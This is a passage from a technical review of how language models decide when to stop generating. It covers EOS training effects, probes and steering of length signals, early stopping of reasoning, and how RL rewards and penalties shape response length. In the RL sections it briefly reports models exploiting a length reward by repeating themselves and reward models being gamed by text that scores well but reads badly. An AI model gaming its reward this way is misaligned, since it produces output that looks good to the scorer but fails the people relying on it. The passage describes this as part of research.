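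To remove the bias, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva had each model write captions for the training images, then adjusted the model to make the EOS at the end of each caption less probable. They repeated this in very small steps until the captions reached 60 tokens. The method uses no detailed captions and no reward for accuracy. It relies on the model to fill the extra length with text that fits the image.

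The models mostly did so. On one set of images with detailed reference captions, the average length of one model's captions rose from 9.9 to 36.6 words, and its score for matching the objects, attributes and relations in the references rose from 30.9 to 47.1 out of 100. In a separate test, a search system had to find the right photograph among similar street scenes from a caption alone. Its success rate with captions from another model, PaliGemma, rose from 27% to 59%.

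Blocking EOS while the model wrote also produced longer captions, but they were much less coherent. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated the coherence of PaliGemma's captions at 3.57 originally, 3.23 after the new training and 1.37 with EOS blocked. For a photograph of two children hugging, the retrained model mentioned a house with lights in its sentence, while the model with EOS blocked finished its caption and then described the hug again in capital letters. Blocking the end-of-thinking token without adding "Wait" was similarly unhelpful.

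The drawback was that the models invented more detail. On COCO images, the share of mentioned objects that did not appear in the reference captions rose from 2.4% to 7.3% for one model and from 3.8% to 4.3% for PaliGemma. These figures overstate the errors because the reference captions are short and leave out many objects in the images. But a second measure, which does not rely on a fixed list of objects, also got worse for all three models, and longer training led to more invention and repetition. One model also became less coherent. The researchers attribute this to its developers using a line break as EOS when the underlying language model had learned a different token.

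*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) reports the reverse problem in LLaVA, an image-and-text model fine-tuned on long, detailed captions. Such captions combine several people's descriptions or the output of specialised vision software, so they can mention small objects that the model cannot detect. If the model has described everything it can detect and gives EOS a substantial probability, but the training caption continues, the loss lowers the probability of EOS and raises the probability of words for something the model can't detect. During this training, the average log-probability of EOS fell even at the actual ends of captions, where the loss pushes it up.

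They also tested what affects the stopping probability. It rose towards the end of a caption, which position alone could explain. But when they blurred the image with noise, leaving less to describe, the stopping probability was higher at the same positions in the same text. It fell when they added a second image or hid the first 30 tokens of the caption from the model. This model's stopping probability depended partly on how much of the image the text had covered, whereas the bracket experiments might suggest that only position matters.

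To address this, Yue and colleagues left EOS out of the softmax wherever the training caption continues. Training at those positions no longer lowers the probability of EOS, while training at the real endings still raises it. After one further round of training on the same data, LLaVA-1.5's captions were about a quarter shorter. The share of captions containing at least one invented object fell from 50% to 37%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell only from 77% to 74%. Further training with the ordinary loss brought no lasting change.

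The length of the training captions matters less than whether they continue at points where the model tends to stop. In another experiment, Yue and colleagues estimated how much each training example encouraged and discouraged stopping, then removed the 20% that discouraged it least relative to how much they encouraged it. The average length of the training examples fell by less than 1%, but the trained model's captions became 74% longer. Removing a random 20% also made the model's captions 19% longer, so part of the effect may be chance.

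Removing the downward pushes has a drawback when developers do it from the start of fine-tuning. In an older LLaVA model, it cut the share of captions with invented objects from 35% to 24%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 65% to 56%. When the ordinary loss and the modified one had equal weight, the shares were 27% and 58%.

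## What a model represents about when it will stop

A language model computes a new stopping probability at every token, so the generation loop doesn't require the length of a reply to be fixed in advance. The model could write one sentence after another and give EOS a high probability only once the text reached a suitable end. But it does a lot of computation for each token, and some of that might concern how much text is still to come.

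Newman and colleagues' bracket experiments showed that hidden states can indicate whether a text could end at the current point. Researchers have more recently studied whether a chat model's hidden states also carry information about an ending that is hundreds of tokens away.

### Estimating the remaining length with a probe

In a transformer, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers, at every layer. A linear probe is a formula that researchers fit to hidden states in order to estimate some other quantity. A probe for the number of tokens remaining after token $t$ has the form

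$$\hat{r}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, $w$ contains one weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers fit the weights on replies whose length they already know, without changing the language model. The probe only computes a weighted sum, so if its estimates are accurate, most of the computation must already have happened inside the model.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted such probes to three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. They used seven sets of prompts. In two sets, the model had to count up or down between 0 and some number up to 300, which fixes the length of the reply. The other five contained school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), problems that call for long reasoning (OpenThoughts) and trivia (TriviaQA). They ran every model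 on every set except Mistral on trivia, which made 20 combinations.

One probe estimated the length of the whole reply from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the reply began. The researchers compared it with a constant guess, the median length for that set of prompts, which has the lowest average error of any single number. The probe did better in all 20 combinations. For Llama, the constant guess was wrong by an average of 59 tokens on GSM8K and 204 on MMLU-Pro, while the probe was wrong by 42 and 117. Across the five natural-language sets, the probe's error was between 57% and 88% of the constant guess's. When Llama counted down from a given number, the constant guess was wrong by 150 tokens and the probe by 5.

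The probe's error of 42 tokens is fairly close to the lowest error possible for an estimate from the prompt alone. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten replies to each GSM8K prompt, the length of each reply differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens on average. However, a formula that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary, with no hidden states, had an error of 50.5 tokens, so it improved on the constant guess by about half as much as the probe did. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore reflect only that certain kinds of question get long answers.

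Another probe estimated the remaining length after every token of the reply. The researchers compared it with a countdown, which took the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token, to test whether the hidden states during the reply add information. For Llama on GSM8K, the average error was 70 tokens for a constant guess, 44 for the countdown and 37 for the probe. The probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13, came within one token of it in two and did worse in five. So in most cases the hidden states during the reply contain information about length that was not available at the end of the prompt. A probe fitted to shuffled lengths did hardly better than the constant guess, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the result.

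The probes did worse on kinds of prompt they had not been fitted to. Probes fitted to one natural-language set beat the constant guess on other sets in 29 of 44 tests. Probes fitted to counting did so in only 2 of 28, and never on natural language. On counting prompts, a probe can do well by picking up the target number in the prompt, which doesn't help it estimate the length of an essay.

Merzouk and colleagues excluded every reply that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens, because they could not know how long it would have been. For Llama, this removed less than 1% of the GSM8K replies but more than 30% of the OpenThoughts replies. The results therefore apply only to replies that ended naturally, and leave open whether a model's hidden states give any sign that a reply will overrun.

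### Knowing a length and keeping to it

The layers in which probes can detect this information depend on the token being examined. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to each layer of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the length of the whole response. At the first token of the response, the probes had almost no success in the early layers, then improved sharply around layer 10. At the last token, they were accurate from layer 2.

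The difference is not surprising, because the response's length at the last token is just the amount of text already written, and a transformer has information about position from the start of its computation. At the first token, the model must predict from the request what sort of response is likely to follow. Only the result at the first token suggests that the model prepares for an ending in advance.

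Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model that is better at measuring length is better at controlling it. They trained four models only to count the words in finished texts. This barely changed how well the models followed instructions about length: one Llama model's score went from 40.9 to 40.7 out of 100, and one Qwen model's from 46.0 to 46.8. But when the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train these models to match a requested length, they scored an average of 3.9 points higher than models given only the reinforcement learning. A model can apparently have information about length that has little effect on where it stops until further training connects the two.

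### The jump at "Wait"

An estimate of the remaining length should fall by about one with each token if a reply goes as expected, and rise if the model finds a mistake and has to start again. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such rises at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they correct themselves. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, because the others rarely made mistakes on GSM8K. Llama did not write "Wait" once in 1,313 replies.

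Qwen wrote "Wait" 55 times in 1,287 replies. The probe's estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at those points. The estimate fell by an average of 0.7 tokens at comparison tokens, which were taken from similar positions in replies where the probe was about equally accurate. It rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the comparison tokens.

In one reply that the researchers chose as an illustration, the model gave "25 years old" as its answer, and the probe's estimate of the tokens remaining dropped to about 7, as it might at the end of a reply. The model then wrote "Wait - that can't be right", and the estimate rose to 277 at "Wait", though about 800 tokens actually remained. All 55 cases came from replies where the probe's estimates were in the less accurate half, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

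The cause of the jump is unclear. The hidden state may reflect the discovery of a mistake and the work needed to correct it. But "Wait" usually comes before a long stretch of text, so the probe may have learned to add about 70 tokens to its estimate whenever that word appears. The comparison tokens do not distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers did not match them by word. Inserting "Wait" after a correct and complete answer, as in budget forcing, could help do so. An equally large jump there would suggest that the word alone is enough to cause it.

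Some indirect evidence suggests that such words accompany a real change. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes on two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to estimate which answer the model currently favoured. Backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the favoured answer, or the model's confidence in it, shifted a great deal, which makes it more likely that "Wait" marks a genuine revision. However, the probes did not measure remaining length, and the finding links backtracking to whole responses rather than to the exact token where the jump occurs.

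### Changing the signal

A probe can show that a model carries information about length, but the information might have no effect on what the model does. Steering tests for an effect. During generation, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state and observe how the output changes:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The list $w$ can be the probe's own weights, scaled to a standard size. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction.

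Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama on the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. At layer 24, the average reply was 155 tokens long with $\alpha = -8$, 227 tokens without steering and 283 tokens with $\alpha = 8$. The unsteered model still assigned fairly high probability to the steered text, but the researchers did not check whether the answers were still correct.

The researchers chose layer 24 after trying three layers, and the other two behaved less predictably. At layer 8, a push of +4 should have made replies longer but shortened them from 232 tokens to 202. At layer 16, the same push made 67% of replies run to the token limit. The researchers did not test pushes in random directions, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. Positive and negative pushes had opposite effects at layer 24, which is evidence against that explanation but doesn't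 rule it out.

Even a clean steering result would show only that changing this signal can change when the model stops, not that the model uses the signal when nobody interferes. For this reason, Merzouk and colleagues avoid saying that the model "plans" the length of its output.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do use the word "planning", in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They studied reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and estimated the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state at the end of the question. The estimates correlated with the actual numbers at more than 0.8. They then subtracted the average hidden state for the easiest mathematics problems from the average for harder ones. Adding this difference to a model's hidden states lengthened its reasoning and subtracting it shortened the reasoning, while the length of the final answer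 stayed about the same.

They also traced part of the effect to the end-of-thinking token. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, subtracting the difference raised this token's score, and adding it lowered the score. The EOS score changed much less. A model can therefore have an internal signal that affects when it finishes its reasoning but has little direct effect on when it ends its turn.

Moderate pushes towards longer reasoning sometimes improved the answers. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 61% to 67%, though stronger pushes brought no further improvement and could make the answers worse. But Sheng and colleagues built their direction from easy and hard problems, so it may represent difficulty, which could lead to longer reasoning without the model having set a length for its answer.

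*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for length information in individual units instead of directions. It found units in the second layer of Llama-2-13B-Chat that were related to output length, and multiplying their values by different factors changed how long the outputs were.

Length can be controlled without finding any such signal in the model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a separate model to estimate how much of a reply remains after each token. During generation, its estimates are used to raise the probability of tokens that lead to shorter or longer replies, as needed. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for hitting an exact length from 30.9 to 64.8 out of 100 without changing Qwen itself. The result shows that length is predictable from the text so far, but gives no evidence that Qwen makes the same prediction.

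### Counting down to a set length

The best evidence that a model uses its own length information comes from tasks that set the length in advance. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." For targets below 11 words, the model's sentences almost always had exactly the requested number of words.

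To find out how, they used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They took two prompts that differed only in the target length and had the model write the longer sentence up to the point where the shorter one would end. They then replaced the hidden state at "-word", the token after the number, with the one from the shorter-target prompt. The score of the required last word rose sharply, so the model was ready to end the sentence early. Copying had this effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none after that. Unlike a steering direction, which researchers calculate, the copied hidden state came from the model's own run on an ordinary prompt.

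Something at layer 18 therefore had to be picking up the target length. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and only three heads at that layer brought much from "-word" to the tokens of the sentence. One was most active early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third was most active just before the end. Their combined output grew steadily as the end approached, whatever the target length, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. The patching shows that the model uses the stored target, but the evidence for the heads' role comes more from when they were active.

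The same heads also work when the target length is not stated. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third string would end at the same point. Replacing the hidden states at the ends of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings made the model predict an earlier end for the third. In ordinary text, probes built from the heads' output responded near the ends of DNA sequences, table cells, haikus and tweets in news articles. The heads' method of comparing position with target length matches a mechanism that earlier work found in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for breaking lines of text at a fixed width.

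All of these are endings of sentences, strings or lines, and Dunefsky and colleagues did not study EOS. When a reply is a single ten-word sentence, the sentence and the reply end together, so the countdown probably affects EOS at least indirectly. Most replies have no set length, and in an open-ended conversation there may be nothing to count down to.

### A model that settles its length before its words

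A text diffusion model, a different kind of language model, makes its expected length directly visible. It starts with a block of random tokens and, instead of writing from left to right, revises the whole block over several steps until the text is stable. Any positions left over after the end of the response contain a padding token, which marks the end of the sequence.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked Google's DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, the model gave padding a probability of nearly 100% at every position beyond 55, although it was still uncertain about most of the words. The finished response had 50 tokens.

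The probability $p_i$ that position $i$ contains padding is also the probability that the response has ended by then. Adding up the chance that each position contains a real token gives the expected length:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

If the first 50 positions are certain to contain text, the next ten each have a 50% chance of being padding, and the rest are certain to be padding, the expected length is 55 tokens. Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences in the photosynthesis prompt and compared the expected length with the final length. The two were close after one step and almost identical after three.

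The number of sentences in the prompt gave the model a strong clue about length, and this test used only one topic. The early length estimate can also change. In another example, the model's early predictions included both one-digit and two-digit answers to a question, and the words after the answer moved by one position when the prediction narrowed to a single digit. Still, the experiment shows that a model can estimate the length of a response before it has chosen the words. In a model that writes from left to right, any similar estimate stays in the hidden states, and researchers need a probe to find it.

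### What stopping for a reason would require

To show that a model stopped because its answer was complete, researchers would have to show at least that completing the answer raised the probability of stopping and that the model would otherwise have continued.

A probe may accurately predict when a model will stop even if the model does not represent whether its answer is complete. The prediction may depend on the difficulty of the question or the usual length of similar replies, neither of which shows whether this particular answer is complete. In a steering experiment, the researchers move the ending by introducing a change that may not be what normally causes the model to stop. Patching does show that a model uses a target length, but the model could meet a ten-word target with a sentence that makes no sense.

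A more direct test would use pairs of replies with the same length and nearly the same wording, where only one of each pair completes the task. Researchers could look for a difference between the two replies' hidden states and copy it from the complete reply into the incomplete one. If the model then stopped, and if removing the difference from the complete reply made it continue, that would be good evidence that the model responds to completion itself.

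### When the answer settles before the model stops

One reason to stop reasoning is that the answer will no longer change. To find when this happens, researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, insert the end-of-thinking token and see what answer the model gives.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, report that when several open reasoning models worked on mathematics, the answer typically stopped changing after about 60% of the reasoning. That point varied widely by task. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most common point was near the very start for simple factual questions, around 80% of the way through for GSM8K and MATH, and around 90% for harder problems.

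In one GSM8K problem, two singers sell a total of 88,000 records, and one sells ten times as many as the other. The model divides 88,000 by 11 to get 8,000. It then writes "Wait, let me double-check that", multiplies 8,000 by 11 and confirms the result.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used the same method on several kinds of task. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, not counting brief changes that quickly reversed. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. When it had to choose a tool, it made the same choice with and without reasoning in about 99% of cases. The answer never changed in 24% of numerical problems and 67% of multiple-choice questions, though a guess among four options would match the final answer fairly often by chance. "Decide early" is therefore a much better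 description of choosing a tool than of solving a numerical problem.

Not all of the later text is waste. Researchers can identify the last change of answer only after the reasoning is over. When the model first reached 8,000, it had not yet done the check that could have exposed an error. This measure does not register a check that confirms an answer, even if the same check would have corrected a wrong one.

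Liu and Wang tried three rules for stopping a model's reasoning early. The first ended the reasoning when ten sentences in a row led to the same answer. The second increased the score of the end-of-thinking token. The third used a small network trained on the model's hidden states to recognise when the answer would no longer change. The table gives the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the reduction in tokens in brackets.

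| Test | Full reasoning | Ten identical answers | Higher end-of-thinking score | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 35.0% | 38.4% (37%) | 38.2% (18%) | 38.0% (48%) |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% (18%) | 87.6% (6%) | 86.8% (33%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% (75%) | 68.0% (51%) | 90.0% (17%) |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 33.3% | 14.1% (76%) | 24.2% (53%) | 30.3% (18%) |
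| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% (82%) | 43.3% (71%) | Not tested |

On factual questions, stopping early saved tokens and improved accuracy, because the model sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one when it continued. On AIME problems, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for ten sentences cut accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model would often have corrected a wrong answer if it had continued.

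The network trained on hidden states did much better on hard problems, although it saved less. Datta and colleagues had similar success with a linear probe that estimated whether the current answer would be the final one. It saved about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Saving 1,000 tokens on numerical problems reduced accuracy by about four points. A single probe fitted to all the tasks worked about as well as a separate probe for each. In the larger models that Boppana and colleagues studied, using a probe to help decide when to stop saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

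The hidden states thus contain fairly good information about whether more reasoning will change the answer, often several hundred tokens before the model stops by itself. The model uses this information only partly, if at all, to decide when to stop. Liu and Wang found that the end-of-thinking token was often among the ten most probable tokens at the end of a sentence, but that words such as "wait", "or" and "but" tended to be more probable.

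## How reinforcement learning rewards and penalises stopping

Supervised training teaches a model when to stop from examples of finished texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and ends some too early and others too late. Training then raises or lowers the probability of stopping according to how those responses scored, so the scoring rule shapes when the model stops.

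### Generation as a decision process

Researchers treat generation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and a whole response is one episode. Adding the chosen token to the prefix gives the next state. The episode ends when the model selects EOS or reaches the token limit.

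*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) notes that only the EOS token receives a score for quality, although that score depends on everything written before it.

Many reinforcement learning problems discount later rewards. If each token multiplied the value of a future reward by 0.999, a score of 1 given a thousand tokens later would be worth only 0.37, and the model would have a reason to finish quickly. Developers of language models usually set this factor to 1, so a score is worth the same however late it comes.

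After scoring a response, the training software computes its advantage $A$, which is how much better it did than expected. It then adjusts the scores that the model gives to tokens. If the stopping probability at some position is $s$, the push on the score of EOS is

$$A(1 - s) \ \text{ where the response ended}, \qquad -A s \ \text{ where it continued}$$

When the advantage $A$ is 1, these pushes are the same as in supervised training. A negative advantage reverses them, so the model becomes less likely to stop where a bad response stopped.

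In the earlier example of supervised training, four of ten replies ended after "Yes.", and the loss was lowest when the model stopped there 40% of the time. Suppose that in reinforcement learning "Yes." alone scores 0.3 and "Yes." with an explanation scores 0.6. The average score is then 0.48, so the short reply has an advantage of −0.18 and the long one has an advantage of +0.12. Both updates make stopping after "Yes." less likely. Unlike the supervised loss, the score doesn't favour keeping the probability at 40%, and with enough training it would approach zero.

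Ahmadian and colleagues prefer to treat the whole response as a single action, because only whole responses receive scores. In their tests, an algorithm built on this view consistently beat PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual choice. The model still generates one token at a time, but if the whole response is the action, choosing where to stop is part of choosing the response.

### The reward model and the KL penalty

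For open-ended requests, the score usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on pairs of responses to the same prompt. People, or sometimes other models, have marked which response in each pair is better. If the reward model gives the two responses scores of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the first is the better one is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

When one answer scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer it. Reward models often give long answers higher scores, which rewards the language model for continuing.

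A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so a language model that chases high scores may drift into text that scores well and reads badly. To limit this, developers add a KL penalty (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions). It charges the model for departing from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before reinforcement learning. In Ivison and colleagues' formula, the reward for token $y_t$ of a response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

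$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} R(x, y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far and $R$ is the reward model's score. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the logarithm gives the drift in units called nats.

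This penalty can determine whether continuing increases the total reward. Suppose that 50 more tokens would raise the score by 0.20 and that each would add 0.1 nats of divergence from the reference model, or 5 nats in total. Continuing then increases the total reward only if $\beta$ is below 0.04. With $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.25, so stopping is better, while with $\beta = 0.0325$ it is 0.1625, so continuing is better. Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 in most runs and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit.

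The drift is never negative on average, but it can be negative for a single sampled token. Suppose the reference model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 40% and 60%, and the trained model gives them 20% and 80%. The logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's is −0.69 for the first token, which earns the model a small bonus, and 0.29 for the second. The average, weighted by the trained model's probabilities, is about 0.09 nats.

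Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* that the KL penalty lowers the reward for longer responses and could keep a model from learning to reason at length. This holds only where the trained model's probabilities for the extra tokens have drifted from the reference model's. The two models are identical at the start of training, so a long response is then penalised no more than a short one. The probability of EOS can drift too. If the reference model gives EOS a probability of 5% at some point and the trained model gives it 50%, the penalty for stopping there is 2.3 nats, or 0.115 after multiplying by $\beta = 0.05$. The penalty therefore also discourages the model from learning to stop in new places.

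The penalty's resistance is often weak. If the only possible replies were "Yes." and "Yes." followed by an explanation, the best policy under the penalty would multiply each reply's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reply's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. If "Yes." alone scored 0.3, the explained reply scored 0.6, and $\beta$ were 0.05, the odds of stopping after "Yes." would fall by a factor of $e^6$, about 400, and the probability would drop from 40% to about 0.2%.

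To offset the effects of drift, Ye and colleagues added a reward for length. The total reward was 80% correctness and 20% length, with the length reward equal to $-C/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $C$ is a constant. Under this formula, going from 100 to 200 tokens raises the reward ten times as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Llama-3.1-8B did not develop longer reasoning when they trained it on mathematics for correctness alone, but with the length reward it began to backtrack and check its work. Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew longer on mathematics even without the length reward, though not on coding. In many cases the models exploited the length reward by repeating themselves.

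### The penalty for never ending

A response that reaches the token limit without EOS has no valid score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) explain in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that a reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training adjusts only the number at EOS, so the others have no defined meaning. In one of their example summaries, the number is −4.87 at the first token, stays mostly negative, and reaches 0.65 at EOS. The number at the last token of an unfinished response would therefore be a more or less arbitrary score.

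The common solution is the "EOS trick", which gives every unfinished response the same low score. Huang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. Their software always sampled 53 tokens, discarded everything after the first EOS and sent the rest to the reward model. A response with no EOS scored −1. The trick gives every response a defined score and encourages the model to finish within the limit.

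Whether a penalty for running past the length limit encourages a model to stop depends on how it compares with the scores of finished responses. Huang and colleagues set the average score of human-written summaries to 0 and the penalty to −1. In one of their examples, a finished summary from a model without reinforcement learning scored −3.4. A model whose finished summaries scored no better than that would score higher by running past the limit. Ivison and colleagues, who did not rescale their scores and allowed 1,024 tokens, used a penalty of −10. With a penalty that large, almost any response that ends scores higher than one that doesn't, even if it breaks off half-finished just before the limit.

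Huang and colleagues' final models always learned to end their summaries. The trick may not be the only reason, because the team had also kept the padding and EOS tokens separate, so the models had already learned to stop during supervised fine-tuning. Ivison and colleagues compared their implementation with four other open-source ones, none of which used the trick.

### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

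Reasoning models often train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. A right answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such training can omit the KL penalty because there is no reward model to exploit. Without that penalty or discounting, a right answer earns the same reward at 500 tokens as at 5,000.

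The training formula can still introduce a preference. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential reasoning model whose responses grew steadily longer during training. GRPO draws a group of responses to each question and computes the advantage of response $i$ from its score $R_i$ and the scores of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

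If four of eight answers are right, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong answers have an advantage of −1. GRPO then averages over the tokens of each response, so each token's weight is the response's advantage divided by its length, $A_i / |y_i|$. A wrong answer of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.01 per token, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives only 0.001 per token.

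The effect on stopping follows from the pushes on EOS. Suppose a model is failing at a hard question and, at token 100, is equally likely to stop with a wrong answer or to continue to a wrong answer at token 1,000. The average push on the score of EOS is

$$0.5 \times (-0.01)(0.5) + 0.5 \times (-0.001)(-0.5) = -0.00225$$

Dividing by length makes the model less likely to stop when both answers are wrong. Without the division, the two terms would cancel, as they should when both choices lead to equally bad results. If both answers were right, the signs would reverse and training would favour stopping early, so GRPO encourages shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

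Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five of the open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of the response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each version. Responses grew longer as scores rose under both versions. Under GRPO, they kept growing after scores began to improve more slowly, while Dr. GRPO restrained this growth. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter.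 A similar comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. Since responses also grew under Dr. GRPO, dividing by length explains only part of the growth.

### How much the division matters

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts that GRPO weights tokens in this way but describes the effect as minor, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in each training step. According to the paper, the bias does more harm in GSPO, a related algorithm that accepts or discards whole responses rather than single tokens when it limits the size of an update.

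Other measurements suggest that GRPO lengthens wrong answers, though sometimes only slightly. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model before and after GRPO on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The average wrong answer grew from 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers were much longer than right ones when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO. Hard questions probably account for some of that gap, since they tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones.

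The bias may affect length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected formula to repeat an experiment on learning from right and wrong answers, and the performance trends did not change.

Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows that dividing by length can reduce accuracy, at least in theory. The analysis concerns a related family of methods that draw one response per request and compare scores across requests. In Schwab's example, there are three possible responses:

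| Response | Steps | Probability | Change in its score after one average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 10% | −0.0019 |
| Right and short | 1 | 10% | +0.0090 |
| Right and long | 100 | 80% | −0.0071 |

The short right response has 100 times the weight per step, so the update mostly favours it. Raising one option in a softmax lowers the others, and the long right response falls furthest because it is the most probable. The wrong response falls less, so its share of the probability grows slightly. The model learns to stop sooner but becomes less accurate.

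In this example, the reversal occurs only if the long responses are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also shows that the reversal requires lengths to vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones, and that a difference in average length between the two groups is not enough. In a simulation of a longer task, dividing by length first lowered the average reward, but the model later recovered and overtook one trained without the division, so a biased update is not always harmful.

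However, the correction makes Dr. GRPO's updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Another algorithm, DAPO, is a compromise that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight per unit of advantage. As of November 2026, the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) still recommends Dr. GRPO when responses grow longer during training but accuracy does not improve.

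### Length penalties and overlong responses

Developers can also put a price on length directly. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount per token:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} - \lambda \times \text{number of tokens}$$

If the length penalty $\lambda$ is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

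When a reasoning model hits its token limit, the checker finds no final answer and gives a score of 0, so training discourages every step of the reasoning, even if it was sound and nearly finished. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes DAPO's remedy, a "soft" penalty on overlong responses that is meant to avoid learning from truncated answers. Unlike a penalty on every token, it applies only past a set length. For example, it might start at 16,000 tokens and rise evenly to 1 at a limit of 20,000, so a right answer of 15,000 tokens would keep its full reward and one of 18,000 would keep half.

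Software can also end failing attempts before the limit. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each sampled token's log-probability falls below that of the model's most probable token, and keeps a running average of the gap. A second model, the critic, estimates the reward still expected from the attempt. When the running average is high relative to that estimate, the software stops the attempt and scores it as a failure.

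Training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics in this way used 22% fewer tokens than PPO and gave an average accuracy of 73.2% on three tests, against 71.2% for PPO. The choice of where to cut mattered, since the model scored 46.3% on the 2024 AIME, while a version that cut off the same share of attempts at random scored 42.4%. PPO scored 45.3%. Some cuts will still be mistaken, because an unusual step can lead to a right answer.

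Because these endings are cutoffs, the failure score discourages the steps that led to the cut rather than directly teaching the model to give up. The token savings come from training, where the software was ending attempts, so they do not show how much shorter the model's own responses became.

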